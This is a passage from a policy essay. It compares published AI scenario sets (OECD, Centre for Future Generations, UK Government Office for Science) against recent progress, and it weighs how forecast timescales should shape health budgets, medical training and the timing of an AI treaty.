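Some organisations avoid choosing a timescale by publishing several scenarios together. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) described futures in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They considered all four plausible on evidence up to October 2025 and gave no probabilities. Progress since then has ruled out their slowest case, in which AI stays at roughly its October 2025 level. For example, AI agents' best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen sixteenfold. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than in that scenario.

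*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, has five scenarios with two endings each. They differ in how fast AI improves and whether one developer or many control it. In the "Plateau" scenario, a shortage of data and money has largely stopped progress by late 2026. In fact, the largest technology companies planned to invest far more than in 2025, and AI improved faster than before. In the "Big AI" scenario, AI makes research 50% faster by early 2026 but can't do original science. The speed-up was a fair guess, though slightly early, but AI has since done original work in mathematics.

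"Plateau" is still useful because one of its endings contains a threshold. After a long slowdown, a single huge training run in 2027 produces reliable agents. Policymakers dismiss it as an isolated success. Four months later, another company releases an open model that rivals the first. Researchers soon break its safeguards, and hackers use the uncensored versions that circulate online. A structural forecaster could test his forecast against this story, since it begins with everything he expects.

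The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) scores AI's capability separately from its adoption, each from 1 to 5. Here is how four of its five scenarios treat health care:

| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | Health care in 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | Public opposition deters some uses, and few jobs disappear |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | Cultural expectations deter some uses, and few jobs disappear |
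| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | AI improves diagnosis and treatment, and people stay involved in most tasks |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | AI brings similar benefits, but does most mental work without people |

In the fifth scenario, Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually every mental task, and an arms race speeds up its adoption. In these scenarios, more capable AI is therefore always used more. The Government Office for Science acknowledges this assumption and notes that the law, culture or slow organisations could prevent wider use. But none of its scenarios combines very capable AI with hospitals that barely use it, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect for many years, so a health ministry would need to write that scenario itself.

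Even the lowest capability score describes AI "substantially more capable" than that of June 2026, but it also assumes that AI in 2030 still can't drive scientific breakthroughs on its own. OpenAI's work in mathematics contradicted that assumption within four months. Scenario sets like these are most useful when someone keeps checking the scenarios and discards those that have failed. So far, forecasts of slow AI progress have failed, while forecasts of slow adoption remain plausible. The sets are less useful for dividing up a budget, because a ministry can't tell from five equally plausible futures how much to spend on each.

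### How long the decision lasts

A forecaster could try to avoid the dispute by using the timescale of the decision at hand. This works well for a hospital's 2027 budget. Even if AI takes over AI research that year, few hospitals could buy, test and install the results before the year ended, so both forecasters would recommend much the same spending.

It is less helpful for medical training. A student who starts medical school in 2027 may not become a specialist until the late 2030s, and the two forecasts differ enormously over that period. She has to choose before the evidence arrives. The ministry can at least compare the possible mistakes. If it cuts training places because it expects AI to replace doctors, and AI doesn't, it will need more than a decade to make up the shortage. If it trains too many doctors, it wastes money and some of them have to change careers. That is a good reason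 to keep the places, even if the minister thinks the event forecast is more likely.

The choice of forecast matters when the two forecasts lead to different actions, and it matters more when the wrong action would be hard to reverse. It matters less for building a power station than for planning a medical career, even though the power station lasts longer. AI needs electricity whether it spreads in five years or fifty, and Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend a more reliable grid.

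A treaty to limit AI is difficult to time because it would have to be in force before a sharp break, and if no break came it could restrict a useful technology for decades. Governments can postpone part of the choice by developing the inspection equipment first. Alexander thinks this would take one or two years, and Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion. That would be a small price for keeping a treaty possible, but if AI companies automate their research before the equipment is ready, governments will have given up the treaty by waiting.
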